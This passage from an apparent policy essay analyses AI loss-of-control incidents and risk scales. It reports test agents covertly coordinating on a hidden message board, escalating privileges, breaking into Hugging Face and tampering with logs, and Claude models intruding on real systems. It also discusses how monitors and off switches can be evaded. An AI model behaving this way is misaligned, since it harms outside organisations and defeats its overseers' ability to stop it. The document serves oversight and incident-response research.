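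Speed and copying can also help defenders. They can use fast AI systems themselves, and they can stop a thousand copies with a single command if all the copies run under one controller.

### What happened in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The intrusion at Hugging Face followed two months of warning signs, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report by OpenAI describe:

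| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other notes on an internal server and reached the internet through it | A team noticed some of this in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | An alert led responders to the notes, but on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff rebuilt it and resumed testing |
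| 8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | Nobody at OpenAI responded |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator rights over an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to stop the tests and discover the link to Hugging Face |

Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents between 7 and 13 July. According to The Decoder, they carried out roughly 17,600 actions against Hugging Face in two and a half days, or about one every 12 seconds.

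People had plenty of time to stop the agents. The agents first obtained Hugging Face's internal credentials on 11 July, three days after they regained internet access and two weeks after OpenAI's responders had found the message board. The response failed because staff saw the activity several times without grasping its significance, and the leaders who handled the July outage made their decisions without knowing about the message board.

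Staff also rebuilt the damaged server without removing the cause. The rebuild erased the message board, but OpenAI had trained the agents while the board existed, and they built another the day after testing resumed. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in the server's storage and used them to regain administrator rights. A break-in can therefore remain dangerous even when nothing from it is still running.

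Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI software for sorting security alerts connected several signals, and AI agents then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Commercial models had refused this work because the logs were full of attack commands, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials without knowing whose agents had attacked it.

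Anthropic took longer to notice its own incidents. Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes them mainly to a misconfiguration. The models had internet access, although their instructions said they did not. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and identified the three incidents the next day. But the earliest dated from April, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

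Nobody intervened while these attacks were under way. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as real but continued, and reached a database containing several hundred rows. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the registry's automatic security removed it about an hour later. An unreleased research model identified its target as real and stopped by itself. Anthropic would like to see more of this behaviour, but warns that three isolated cases cannot show that newer models are better.

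Meta reported a similar case in early August, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both turned off safeguards that they use in released products so they could measure what the models could do. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about those products, but good evidence about how well leading labs notice and handle surprises.

### When an off switch works

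OpenAI's agents had reached several other companies' systems, but OpenAI could stop the agents by stopping the model behind them, because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers. An off switch works well when the operators know what the system needs to run, control those resources, and can do without the system for a while.

Large models usually need specialised hardware, which makes a failing system easier to stop. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small number of cloud providers run most of the best models. Even an agent that has moved to a new computer may have to send every step of its reasoning through one of these companies, which can cut it off.

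Finding every copy is harder. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the model family responsible, but found another version still running on 29 July. If a search finds each copy with probability $r$, independently of the others, it finds all $n$ copies with probability

$$r^n$$

A search with a 99% chance of finding each copy of a system has only a 37% chance of finding all of a hundred copies. If the copies can replicate themselves, a single survivor needs seven doublings to become more than a hundred again. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. They can run it without the developer's involvement, which let Hugging Face use one in an emergency but also means the developer cannot shut it down.

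It is uncertain how close current systems are to evading an off switch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against attempts to stop it. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months. Veiga reports that in September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months without more work on safeguards. However, Bengio and colleagues' Safety Report considers the likelihood and timing of loss of control unusually ambiguous.

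Sienicki and Sienicki list human dependence among the reasons why an off switch may not be enough. Even if the switch works, people may not dare to use it. If an AI system balances a power grid and no remaining staff can do so by hand, switching it off may cause the blackout that the operators want to prevent.

### Accidents and adversaries

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher argues that the right response depends on whether an AI system is working against the responders. An accidental loss of control arises from the way systems interact or from how much people rely on them. For example, trading agents may react to each other faster than people can follow. Disconnecting the agents from each other ends the problem, so he recommends automatic circuit breakers that are easy to reset. In an adversarial loss of control, a system deliberately undermines human control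 and adapts to what the responders do. For these cases, he recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures, each kept in place until people have verified that the threat is gone.

He also distinguishes three classes of severity:

| Class | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no major restrictions on infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, isolation, points at which a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, use of other AI systems against it |
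| 1: major restrictions on infrastructure | Regulators order shutdowns, divide national networks and control computing power | Authorities disconnect networks, deny computing power and coordinate internationally |
| 2: emergency shutdown of infrastructure | Several countries shut down systems together | Authorities cut power and production despite catastrophic damage |

Containment only stops the harm from growing, so responders also have to neutralise the threat before they lift the restrictions. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI system that hides pieces of itself on consumer devices, along with a simple program that monitors the news and reassembles them once the authorities relax. No system is known to have done this, but the keys left behind at OpenAI are a small example of why cleanup matters.

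Responders may not know at first which kind of incident they face. OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test, and nothing suggests they set out to escape human control. Yet they got around each new barrier, as an adversary would. A sensible rule would be to try a quick reset once, then treat the system as an adversary if the problem returns.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework, and expects a response to succeed even where both work poorly. This seems too optimistic. His framework is meant for much worse events than those of July, but OpenAI could have stopped its tests at any time in the weeks before the breach. It did not, because its staff had misread the signs.

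### Warning signs

The Institute for Security and Technology tries to make such signs easier to read with a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal that fitted the training but not the new situation, and drift in behaviour. Warning levels run from 0, where nobody has observed any indicator, to 5, where control has broken down and corrections no longer work.

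At Level 1, indicators appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes cases with three or more indicators, strategic concealment or measurable harm. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents acted only within a controlled test until they got out, which suggests Level 1. Within days they had harmed another company and, as Greenblatt found, tried to tamper with logs, which suggests Level 4. An organisation that relied on these definitions and waited for the level to rise gradually would have had little warning. It would do better to ask what an agent could reach next if its behaviour continued.

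Bollinger and colleagues examine what outsiders could detect from public information. They interviewed 14 experts and identified 12 kinds of observable trace, three of which they would give priority:

- conversations that users publish, in which an AI system deceives or manipulates them;
- unexpected network connections, or signs that a system is copying itself to other computers;
- differences between what a system tells its operators and what it does.

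The experts also thought it suspicious when a system did far more than its task required, or used very sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose. OpenAI's agents fit the second description because they chained together unknown software flaws to get the answers to a test.

Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that public information cannot reveal loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The most useful records, such as internal logs, belong to AI companies, and an agent that runs entirely on local computers leaves fewer traces elsewhere. But outsiders can compare cases across companies and may notice a pattern that each company sees only in part. Bollinger and colleagues also recommend watching the people who use AI systems, because users check an agent less carefully as it proves useful.

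### How far the comparison with markets and reactors holds

Gruetzemacher models his circuit breakers on automatic trading halts and on the emergency shutdown (scram) of nuclear reactors, in which control rods enter the core within seconds and stop the chain reaction. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, so they drop if the power fails. He wants AI circuit breakers to follow the same principle and disconnect the system if the breaker itself fails.

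A breaker that disconnects a failing system is a good default in a test laboratory, where nobody needs the system to continue. In an intensive care unit, disconnection could kill a patient. A breaker there might instead transfer control to a simpler machine or a nurse, if the hospital has kept one ready.

The comparison is weak in two other ways. First, temperature and pressure show when a reactor is in danger, as prices do for a market, but AI agents have no equivalent measure. Second, an AI system might find a way around its safeguards, which a chain reaction cannot do. An automatic stop with a fixed threshold may work well against runaway interactions between AI systems, but poorly against a system that learns to stay just below the threshold.

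A system can still cause harm after it is stopped. A nuclear reactor's fuel continues to produce heat after shutdown, at first about 6% of the normal output, and needs cooling. In March 2011, the three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically when an earthquake struck. A tsunami then knocked out the power supply for the cooling systems, and all three melted down. Similarly, stopping an AI system may leave behind stolen credentials or corrupted data, or cut off a service that people cannot do without.

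### The cost of a false alarm

Suppose an alarm is genuine with probability $q$, stopping the system costs $C$ whether or not the alarm is genuine, and stopping it now would prevent harm worth $H$ if it is. On average, stopping is worthwhile if

$$qH > C, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{C}{H}$$

If a lab can pause an experiment for €10,000 and might prevent €10 million of harm, it should pause if the alarm has more than a 0.1% chance of being genuine. If a hospital group would lose €5 million by stopping its AI system to prevent the same harm, it should wait until the chance is above 50%. But $H$, the harm that stopping can still prevent, shrinks as the damage proceeds, so stopping may prevent little by the time the hospital group is sure the alarm is genuine.

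A tested fallback can ease this dilemma. If the hospital's staff can work without the AI system for a few days, and a stop costs only €500,000, the group should act at any probability above 5%. Gruetzemacher argues similarly for investing in backup supplies of food, medicine and power. Leaders who know that a shutdown will do limited damage are more likely to order one in time.

In line with this reasoning, OpenAI has made pausing the default response to its most severe alerts. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors find worrying behaviour. If the alert is in the most severe category, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, a severe alert on 27 June would probably have led to a pause, because responders had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI is also working on a way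 to terminate tests automatically if nobody answers, and ultimately wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Too many false alarms could undermine these measures, because staff would tend to dismiss later alerts.

The most extreme measures would cause deaths. Gruetzemacher expects a shutdown in Class 2 to disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so he demands extremely high confidence that the threat is real. He concedes that it may not be possible to reach such confidence quickly. Class 2 is therefore a poor plan to rely on, which is a strong reason to stop systems earlier, when a mistaken shutdown would still do little harm.

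### Preparing for an emergency

Governments have begun to plan for AI emergencies. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Chatham House suggests that international bodies prepare protocols they can activate without a new treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which already coordinates responses to financial crises, could extend its arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

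RAND has done some of the most detailed work. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments help protect model weights, and that governments and developers build strong safety cultures. Securing weights matters for response as well as prevention, because a developer cannot switch off a stolen copy. According to Gruetzemacher, RAND's Michael Vermeer has examined last resorts, including a global internet shutdown and specialised AI systems that hunt down a rogue one. The shutdown would be particularly difficult to carry out completely. The hunting system would probably need to be about as unconstrained as its target to succeed, so it might also become a threat.

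RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which a simulated US National Security Council responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The Institute for Security and Technology held two exercises and found that policymakers knew little about the consequences of losing control. Such exercises show whether leaders understand their options and know who has the authority to choose between them, but they cannot show whether a shutdown would work.

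### Drills that would show whether a response is fast enough

A lab could test its whole response by having a harmless agent imitate the early behaviour of OpenAI's agents, without telling the staff on duty. It should record when somebody notices, when somebody orders a stop and when the last process ends. Some drills should be at night and at weekends, since the agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. If all of $n$ independent drills succeed, the lab can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about $3/n$, which is 5% for 60 drills.

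The lab then has to compare the response time with the intervention window for each kind of harm. OpenAI's two 30-minute periods total an hour, in which agents working at the pace of the Hugging Face attack would take about 290 actions. An hour would have been more than enough in July, when the window lasted days. It would be too slow against an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds, where only an automatic stop or a limit on access can help.

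Other measurements would cover the later steps:

- **Completeness.** The lab hides marked, harmless processes across its systems, orders a full shutdown and counts how many survive. It would have to hide and find about 300 to be confident of missing fewer than 1%.
- **Dependence.** A hospital or grid operator turns off its AI system on a planned day, with the system on standby, and records how much of the service staff can maintain and for how long.
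- **Recovery.** After staff have cleaned and restored a system, testers try to get back in using only what the simulated intruder left behind.
- **False alarms.** The lab includes harmless but odd-looking activity in its drills, and measures how often staff stop it and how long they take to restart the work.

Someone other than the lab should choose when drills take place and publish the results. METR allowed companies to withdraw silently from its assessment at any point before they approved the use of their confidential information. Drills on the same terms could produce a misleadingly good record, because a company that failed could drop out.

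## Where human oversight capacity appears in existing risk scales

Risk scales turn judgements about very different dangers into numbers, colours or levels, so that people can compare the dangers and decide which need attention first. If a lab becomes slower at stopping its agents in drills, its risk has gone up even if its models haven't changed, and a good scale would reflect that.

On a risk scale that takes oversight capacity into account, a company's rating should get worse when its monitors stop a smaller share of dangerous faults, even if its model is no more capable and makes no more mistakes. Suppose the monitors stop 90% of dangerous faults in time, but only 60% after the company switches to a model that writes out less of its reasoning. The share of faults that get through rises from 10% to 40%, so the risk is four times as high.

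### The Torino scale for asteroids

Several scales for AI and other catastrophic risks imitate the Torino scale, which rates asteroids from 0 to 10. The astronomer Richard Binzel proposed it, and astronomers adopted it at a meeting in Turin in 1999. The rating depends on an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth and on the energy of the impact if it did. Stahl (2025), in *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)*, explains the levels and the response that each one calls for:

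| Level | Danger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Less than a one-in-a-million chance of impact, or an object too small to do harm | None |
| 1 | Up to a 1% chance of an impact at least as powerful as a nuclear bomb | Astronomers keep measuring, and the public can ignore it |
| 2–4 | A small chance of destroying a city, or a larger chance of destroying a city or region | At level 3, the public should pay attention if the impact could come within ten years |
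| 5–7 | A serious threat of regional or global devastation | Governments start planning, at level 7 even a century ahead |
| 8–10 | A near-certain impact with local, regional or global damage | Stop the asteroid if possible |

The Torino Scale has no term for people's ability to deflect an asteroid. This omission matters little, because observing an asteroid does not change its orbit, and better telescopes only improve the forecast. In December 2004, astronomers briefly estimated an almost 3% chance that the asteroid Apophis would hit the Earth, and it became the only object ever to reach level 4. Further measurements ruled out the impact, and Apophis is now at level 0.

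Human oversight affects how dangerous an AI system is, because people who notice a fault can stop it. An AI risk scale that uses only the two terms of the asteroid scale therefore leaves out oversight, one of the factors that determine the risk.

### The AI version

The physicist Tommaso Dorigo first sketched a Torino scale for AI, with seven threats, in a post on the website Science 2.0. Dorigo, Brown and colleagues (2025) extended it to ten threats in *Artificial Intelligence in Science and Society*. They rate each threat over three periods: the next 10 years, 10 to 30 years from now, and later.

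For each time span they choose one of five likelihoods: very low (a probability of 0.01% or less), low (0.01% to 1%), medium (1% to 10%), high (10% to 50%) or very high (50% or more). They also choose one of three levels of severity. Together these give a threat index from 0 to 10:

| Severity | Meaning | Threat index |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Effects limited to one region, system or topic | 0 to 3 |
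| Medium | Major disruption to society, the environment or the well-being of many people | From 4 at very low likelihood to 8 at high likelihood |
| High | Could become a threat to human existence | 9 at very low likelihood, 10 at any higher one |

Their comments on the ten threats often mention how people might respond:

| Threat | Main comments |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | Already happening, though countermeasures may contain it in the longer term |
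| False news and manipulation of opinion | Very likely now, with effective countermeasures likely in the medium term |
| Authoritarian regimes | Serious and hard to mitigate, because regimes would only pretend to cooperate with international bodies |
| Disruption of stock markets | Medium severity, and existing safeguards may be too slow |
| Disruption of education | A passing problem, as schools adapt |
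| AI-powered weapons | Medium likelihood for the first 30 years, high after that |
| A divide between users and opponents of new technology | Remedies often exist but need planning |
| Handing control of critical systems to AI | Medium severity, and less likely over time |
| Superintelligence with the wrong goals | Very unlikely, but the greatest concern in every time span |
| Effects of job automation | Medium likelihood and severity, with lower severity in the long term |

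These comments discuss people's ability to respond, but the index has no separate term for it. Dorigo and colleagues warn that trading halts may be too slow to cope with a superintelligent system. They are most concerned about a superintelligence with the wrong goals, partly because no countermeasure would be possible afterwards. They quantify neither point, so readers cannot work out how much a faster halt or a tested countermeasure would lower the index.

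Expectations about countermeasures affect the ratings indirectly, through the likelihoods. The threat closest to a loss of oversight is the handover of critical systems to AI, which Dorigo and colleagues illustrate with Petrov's false alarm. They expect the likelihood of this threat to fall from medium to low or very low as people gain confidence in their validation methods and design better countermeasures. But if models learn to recognise tests, people may gain confidence in methods that no longer work, and the rating would improve even though the danger had grown.

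### Why the worst threats always score 9 or 10

Any threat to human existence scores at least 9, provided its likelihood is above zero. The asteroid scale distinguishes much more finely between events of this size:

| Chance of a civilisation-threatening event | Asteroid scale | AI scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% or less | 2 or lower | 9 |
| 0.01% to 1% | 6 | 10 |
| 1% to 99% | 7 | 10 |
| More than 99% | 10 | 10 |

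If weaker monitors raised the probability of an existential catastrophe from 5% to 20%, the AI index would stay at 10. It would also stay at 10 if better oversight cut the probability from 40% to 0.02%, a factor of 2,000. A cut from 40% to 0.005% would lower the index from 8 to 4 for a medium-severity threat, but only from 10 to 9 for an existential one.

Dorigo and colleagues chose this rule because they think even a remote chance of such an event deserves undivided attention. The rule makes sense for deciding what to worry about, but an index that is always at or near its maximum can't show people who are already worried whether their safeguards help. The rule also conflicts with another aim of the scale, to direct attention to the threats with the largest product of likelihood and severity, because that product would fall whenever better oversight made a catastrophe less likely.

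The paper calls its numbers "manifestly subjective" and argues that the benefit comes from filling in the table, which makes people consider how AI could do harm in every area of life. In his post on Science 2.0, Dorigo says more bluntly that the values cannot be a basis for decisions such as where to spend money. The rating for AI weapons shows how subjective the numbers are, since the post gave them a low likelihood over the next ten years and the paper gives them a medium one.

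This is a good defense of rough numbers, but it also makes the missing term more important. If a scale is useful because of the questions it makes people ask, it should include the question of whether anyone could notice and stop the harm, even if the answers are rough.

### Colours for the effort required

In *Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) propose six colours, from white to purple, for rating dangers to humanity over the next hundred years. They rate asteroids green, and natural pandemics, supervolcanoes and global warming yellow. They rate full-scale nuclear war, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and a large global food shortfall orange, and AI red.

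The colour stands for a range of probabilities when experts know how likely a danger is, but nobody knows this for AI, so its colour stands for how much preventive action is required. Turchin and Denkenberger object that a probability alone leaves out whether people can prevent the danger, how uncertain the estimate is and when the danger might arrive. They also argue that the action required often depends little on the exact probability. For example, a homeowner should install the same smoke alarm whether the yearly chance of a fire is 0.1% or 0.3%.

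However, the effort a danger requires is different from the effort people can make. Two countries might both be rated red because they need equally strict control of AI, even if one has skilled inspectors and the other has none. In the test case, experts might decide that weaker monitors call for more preventive action, but this would hardly affect a single colour that covers all AI risk over a century. The scale is meant for communicating with the public and policymakers, which is easier with few, stable colours.

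A reader of their summary on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested plotting how each risk grows over time and marking the points after which it escalates irreversibly. For AI, such a chart would show how much time is left to intervene.

### Degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues include people's ability to counter an AI system in their scale, which rates scenarios by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by preventing the AI system from doing more damage and by halting the process it has already started. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall. Persistence does not include the difficulty of recovery, which corresponds to standing the fallen dominoes up again.

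The two axes give three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm but is easy to contain. The economic damage stays below about $1.4 billion, a limit that comes from a US government assessment of national risks.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is hard to contain, but people can eventually do it, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent, as with human extinction.

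Stix and colleagues searched 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 gave enough detail to estimate the economic damage. Eight of these are bounded and four are strict.

The chart of these scenarios has a serious limitation. Published scenarios rarely contain enough information about how hard the harm would be to interrupt, so Stix and colleagues used the estimate of economic damage for both axes. If $D$ is the damage in dollars, an event's position on each axis is

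$$100 \times \frac{\log_{10} D}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

which reaches 100 at 550 trillion dollars. Imagine two events that each cost 10 billion dollars. In one, operators stop a runaway trading system within an hour. In the other, an AI system keeps breaking into company networks for a year because nobody can find all its copies. Both events score 68 for severity and 68 for persistence, although the second was far harder to stop. Stix and colleagues accept that the two quantities can differ but consider them nearly equivalent for their 12 scenarios. As a result, the persistence axis adds no information to the chart. Records of how long it takes to stop real incidents could eventually fix this.

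Persistence also describes an event, but oversight can weaken long before one occurs. In the test case nothing has gone wrong yet, so there is nothing to place on the chart. A minor event can also reveal very poor oversight. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably count as a Deviation, because the harm was limited and easy to stop, yet OpenAI's staff had misread the warning signs for weeks. Stix and colleagues recognise that some deviations may be early warnings of worse events, and that people may be unable to say when they lost control. They left human disempowerment out of their taxonomy because it was too uncertain for their method.

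### What 272 experts estimated

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked experts to estimate the risks directly. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. It covered 24 risks, and each expert estimated the severity of only those they knew about.

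For each risk they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. The full definitions cover ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
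| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic suppression of voters |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

These levels measure only the size of the harm. A loss of $5 billion is severe whether or not people could have stopped it.

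The experts considered two scenarios. In the first, companies and governments carry on as they are. In the second, they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The experts' average probabilities of catastrophe by 2030 included:

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
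| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the research team, notes that most risk governance frameworks would treat such a probability as intolerable.

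These numbers are probably more useful for comparing risks than for judging how large any of them is. The participants were AI risk specialists, some of whom had volunteered, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for far larger catastrophes. The participants also answered before the break-ins of July 2026, which might have changed some of their minds.

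The gap between the two scenarios roughly indicates how much the experts think people can reduce the risk. The probability of catastrophe falls by about 40% for concentration of power and by nearly 60% for competition. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the second scenario short, so each expert may have imagined different measures. One expected much of the improvement to come from slower AI progress and rules requiring labs to adopt basic internal security. The study therefore cannot show the effect of better oversight alone.

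### Opacity and loss of control in the expert study

Three of the 24 risks are failures of oversight capacity: a lack of transparency, which makes it hard to explain AI decisions or correct errors; a loss of human agency as people delegate key decisions to AI; and a failure of governance to keep pace with AI. The probability of catastrophe from governance failure was about 14% with business as usual. Even with pragmatic efforts, every risk in the study, including lack of transparency, had at least a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe. The risk closest to loss of control, which was not listed separately, was AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones.

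The experts disagreed about whether opacity belongs on such a list. One did not consider it "a risk with meaningful societal implications in itself", because its effects appear under other risks. Another thought it leaves people extremely vulnerable to a broader range of dangers, since a model can be right for the wrong reasons and then fail unexpectedly. These views are compatible if opacity is a risk factor, something that makes other risks worse without causing harm by itself.

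Experts made similar comments about systems of many interacting agents. One feared that people would lose track of millions of agents but depend on them too much to turn them off. Another saw such systems more as a catalyst for other risks than as a risk in themselves.

A list that mixes risk factors with outcomes makes double counting likely. If an opaque model conceals a plan to seize power and carries it out, experts could count the same catastrophe under opacity, conflicting goals and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures do not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the outcomes are probably correlated.

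The study also asked who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. Experts rated users and the public as the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments as the most responsible. Saeri and colleagues define vulnerability by how much contact people have with AI and how badly a failure would hurt them. Climate researchers usually also include a lack of capacity to cope. The study counts the ability to act as part of responsibility, along with the duty to act and how much someone contributes to the harm. Because the experts gave one rating for all three, the high score for governments may reflect their duty to act and doesn't establish that they are able to.

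### Company thresholds

AI companies mostly use thresholds instead of scales. A typical threshold describes a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and requires stronger safeguards once a model has it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and one with "Critical" capability could open up new ones. The framework applies these thresholds to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. One of OpenAI's criteria for choosing these areas was that the harm would be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. This criterion concerns people's ability to counter harm, but OpenAI uses it only to decide which areas to track, not to rate particular models.

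The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for weapons and for AI research. A model crossed an AI research threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to explain how it was dealing with the risks of misalignment.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 came closer to setting a threshold for oversight. A model reaches the first level of "instrumental reasoning" if it is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out that it could undermine human control. It reaches the second level if the company still cannot rule this out while monitoring the model's output, including its written reasoning. In the test case, a model that writes out less of its reasoning might therefore cross the second threshold without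 becoming better at any other task. But the threshold still concerns the model's abilities, so a model would not cross it if monitoring deteriorated because each employee had to supervise ten times as many agents.

All three companies consider oversight when deciding whether safeguards are strong enough for a model that has crossed a capability threshold. For models below the thresholds, they have much less need to show that people can still follow and correct the model's work. The thresholds also give no warning of human mistakes like those at OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion.

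The EU Code of Practice lists the level of human oversight among the sources of systemic risk. However, it tells companies to define their risk tiers by what a model can do. Companies can choose whether to add tiers based on other measures, such as failing oversight.

Another approach is to set thresholds for risk itself. In 2024 Leonie Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI recommended that companies decide how much risk is acceptable and use this to help set capability thresholds. They advised companies to base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because risk estimates are still too unreliable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has also proposed risk tiers for advanced AI. If tiers depend on the probability and severity of harm, weaker oversight can move a system into a higher tier even if the model does not change. In the test case, the expected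 harm would quadruple, provided the estimate includes how many faults the monitors stop.

OpenAI has proposed tying shared limits on superintelligence to oversight. A company could also set such a threshold for itself without waiting for other labs to agree. For example, it could commit to restricting its agents' access whenever its monitors and reviewers catch fewer than 80% of the faults that testers plant in the agents' work. The company could then cross the threshold by deploying a more deceptive model or by hiring too few reviewers.

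## How to include the loss of human capacity in a risk calculation

Analysts usually calculate the risk from a threat by multiplying its probability by its expected severity, as *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* explains for existential hazards. Weak oversight can raise both numbers, but they do not measure how much of the risk comes from it. Several fields have found ways to separately quantify people's ability to notice and stop harm.

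### What a risk factor contributes

The most general method comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). According to the summary in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), Ord's risk factors include anything that reduces people's ability to respond to an existential catastrophe, so loss of oversight counts as one. Ord measures a factor by how much the risk would fall if people brought the factor to its best achievable level:

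$$\text{contribution} = P(X \mid f_{\text{now}}) - P(X \mid f_{\text{best}})$$

Here $X$ is an existential catastrophe, $f_{\text{now}}$ is the present level of the factor and $f_{\text{best}}$ the best level that people could achieve.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord applies this to war between great powers. He puts the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and thinks it would be about a tenth lower if such a war were certain not to happen. The threat of war therefore contributes one sixtieth, or about 1.7 percentage points. This figure has the same unit as the risk from a direct threat, so Ord can compare the two. He concludes that the threat of war matters far more than asteroids.

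For oversight, the factor could be the share of dangerous faults that people and their tools fail to stop in time. The best achievable share is above zero, so an assessor who compares today's oversight with perfect oversight will count risk that nobody could remove. Ord's book also defines a factor's potential as how much the risk would rise if the factor reached its worst level. Potential may be the more important number for AI, because oversight that works tolerably today could become much worse as the capability gap widens.

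Ord's estimate for war is a judgement about the total risk. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022) instead estimates the probability of each step on several paths from war to catastrophe, and arrives at 1% to 2% by 2100. The two results agree less than they seem to, because Ord's main reason is that hostile countries cooperate badly against other dangers, and poppinfresh left that path out as too uncertain to estimate. An assessor of AI oversight would also have to decide whether to include paths that are hard to estimate. A total that omits one is better read as a minimum than as a best guess.

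### Scores for detection, control and coping

Engineers often work with scores instead of probabilities. In failure mode and effects analysis, which dates from the late 1950s, they list the ways in which each part of a product can fail and give each failure three scores from 1 to 10. One is for severity, one for how often the failure occurs, and one for detection. A detection score of 10 means that the planned checks will almost certainly miss the failure. Engineers then traditionally multiply the scores to get a risk priority number:

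$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

Oversight requires people to detect mistakes and to act on them in time, and the detection score measures only the first. Factory staff who find a cracked part before it ships have time to replace it. But an AI agent's mistake may be obvious to everyone and still be impossible to stop, and a good detection score is then misleading.

ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in cars, covers the other half. Engineers rate how well a driver, or someone else on the road, could avoid harm if a fault occurred:

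| Class | Meaning | Share of people who could avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

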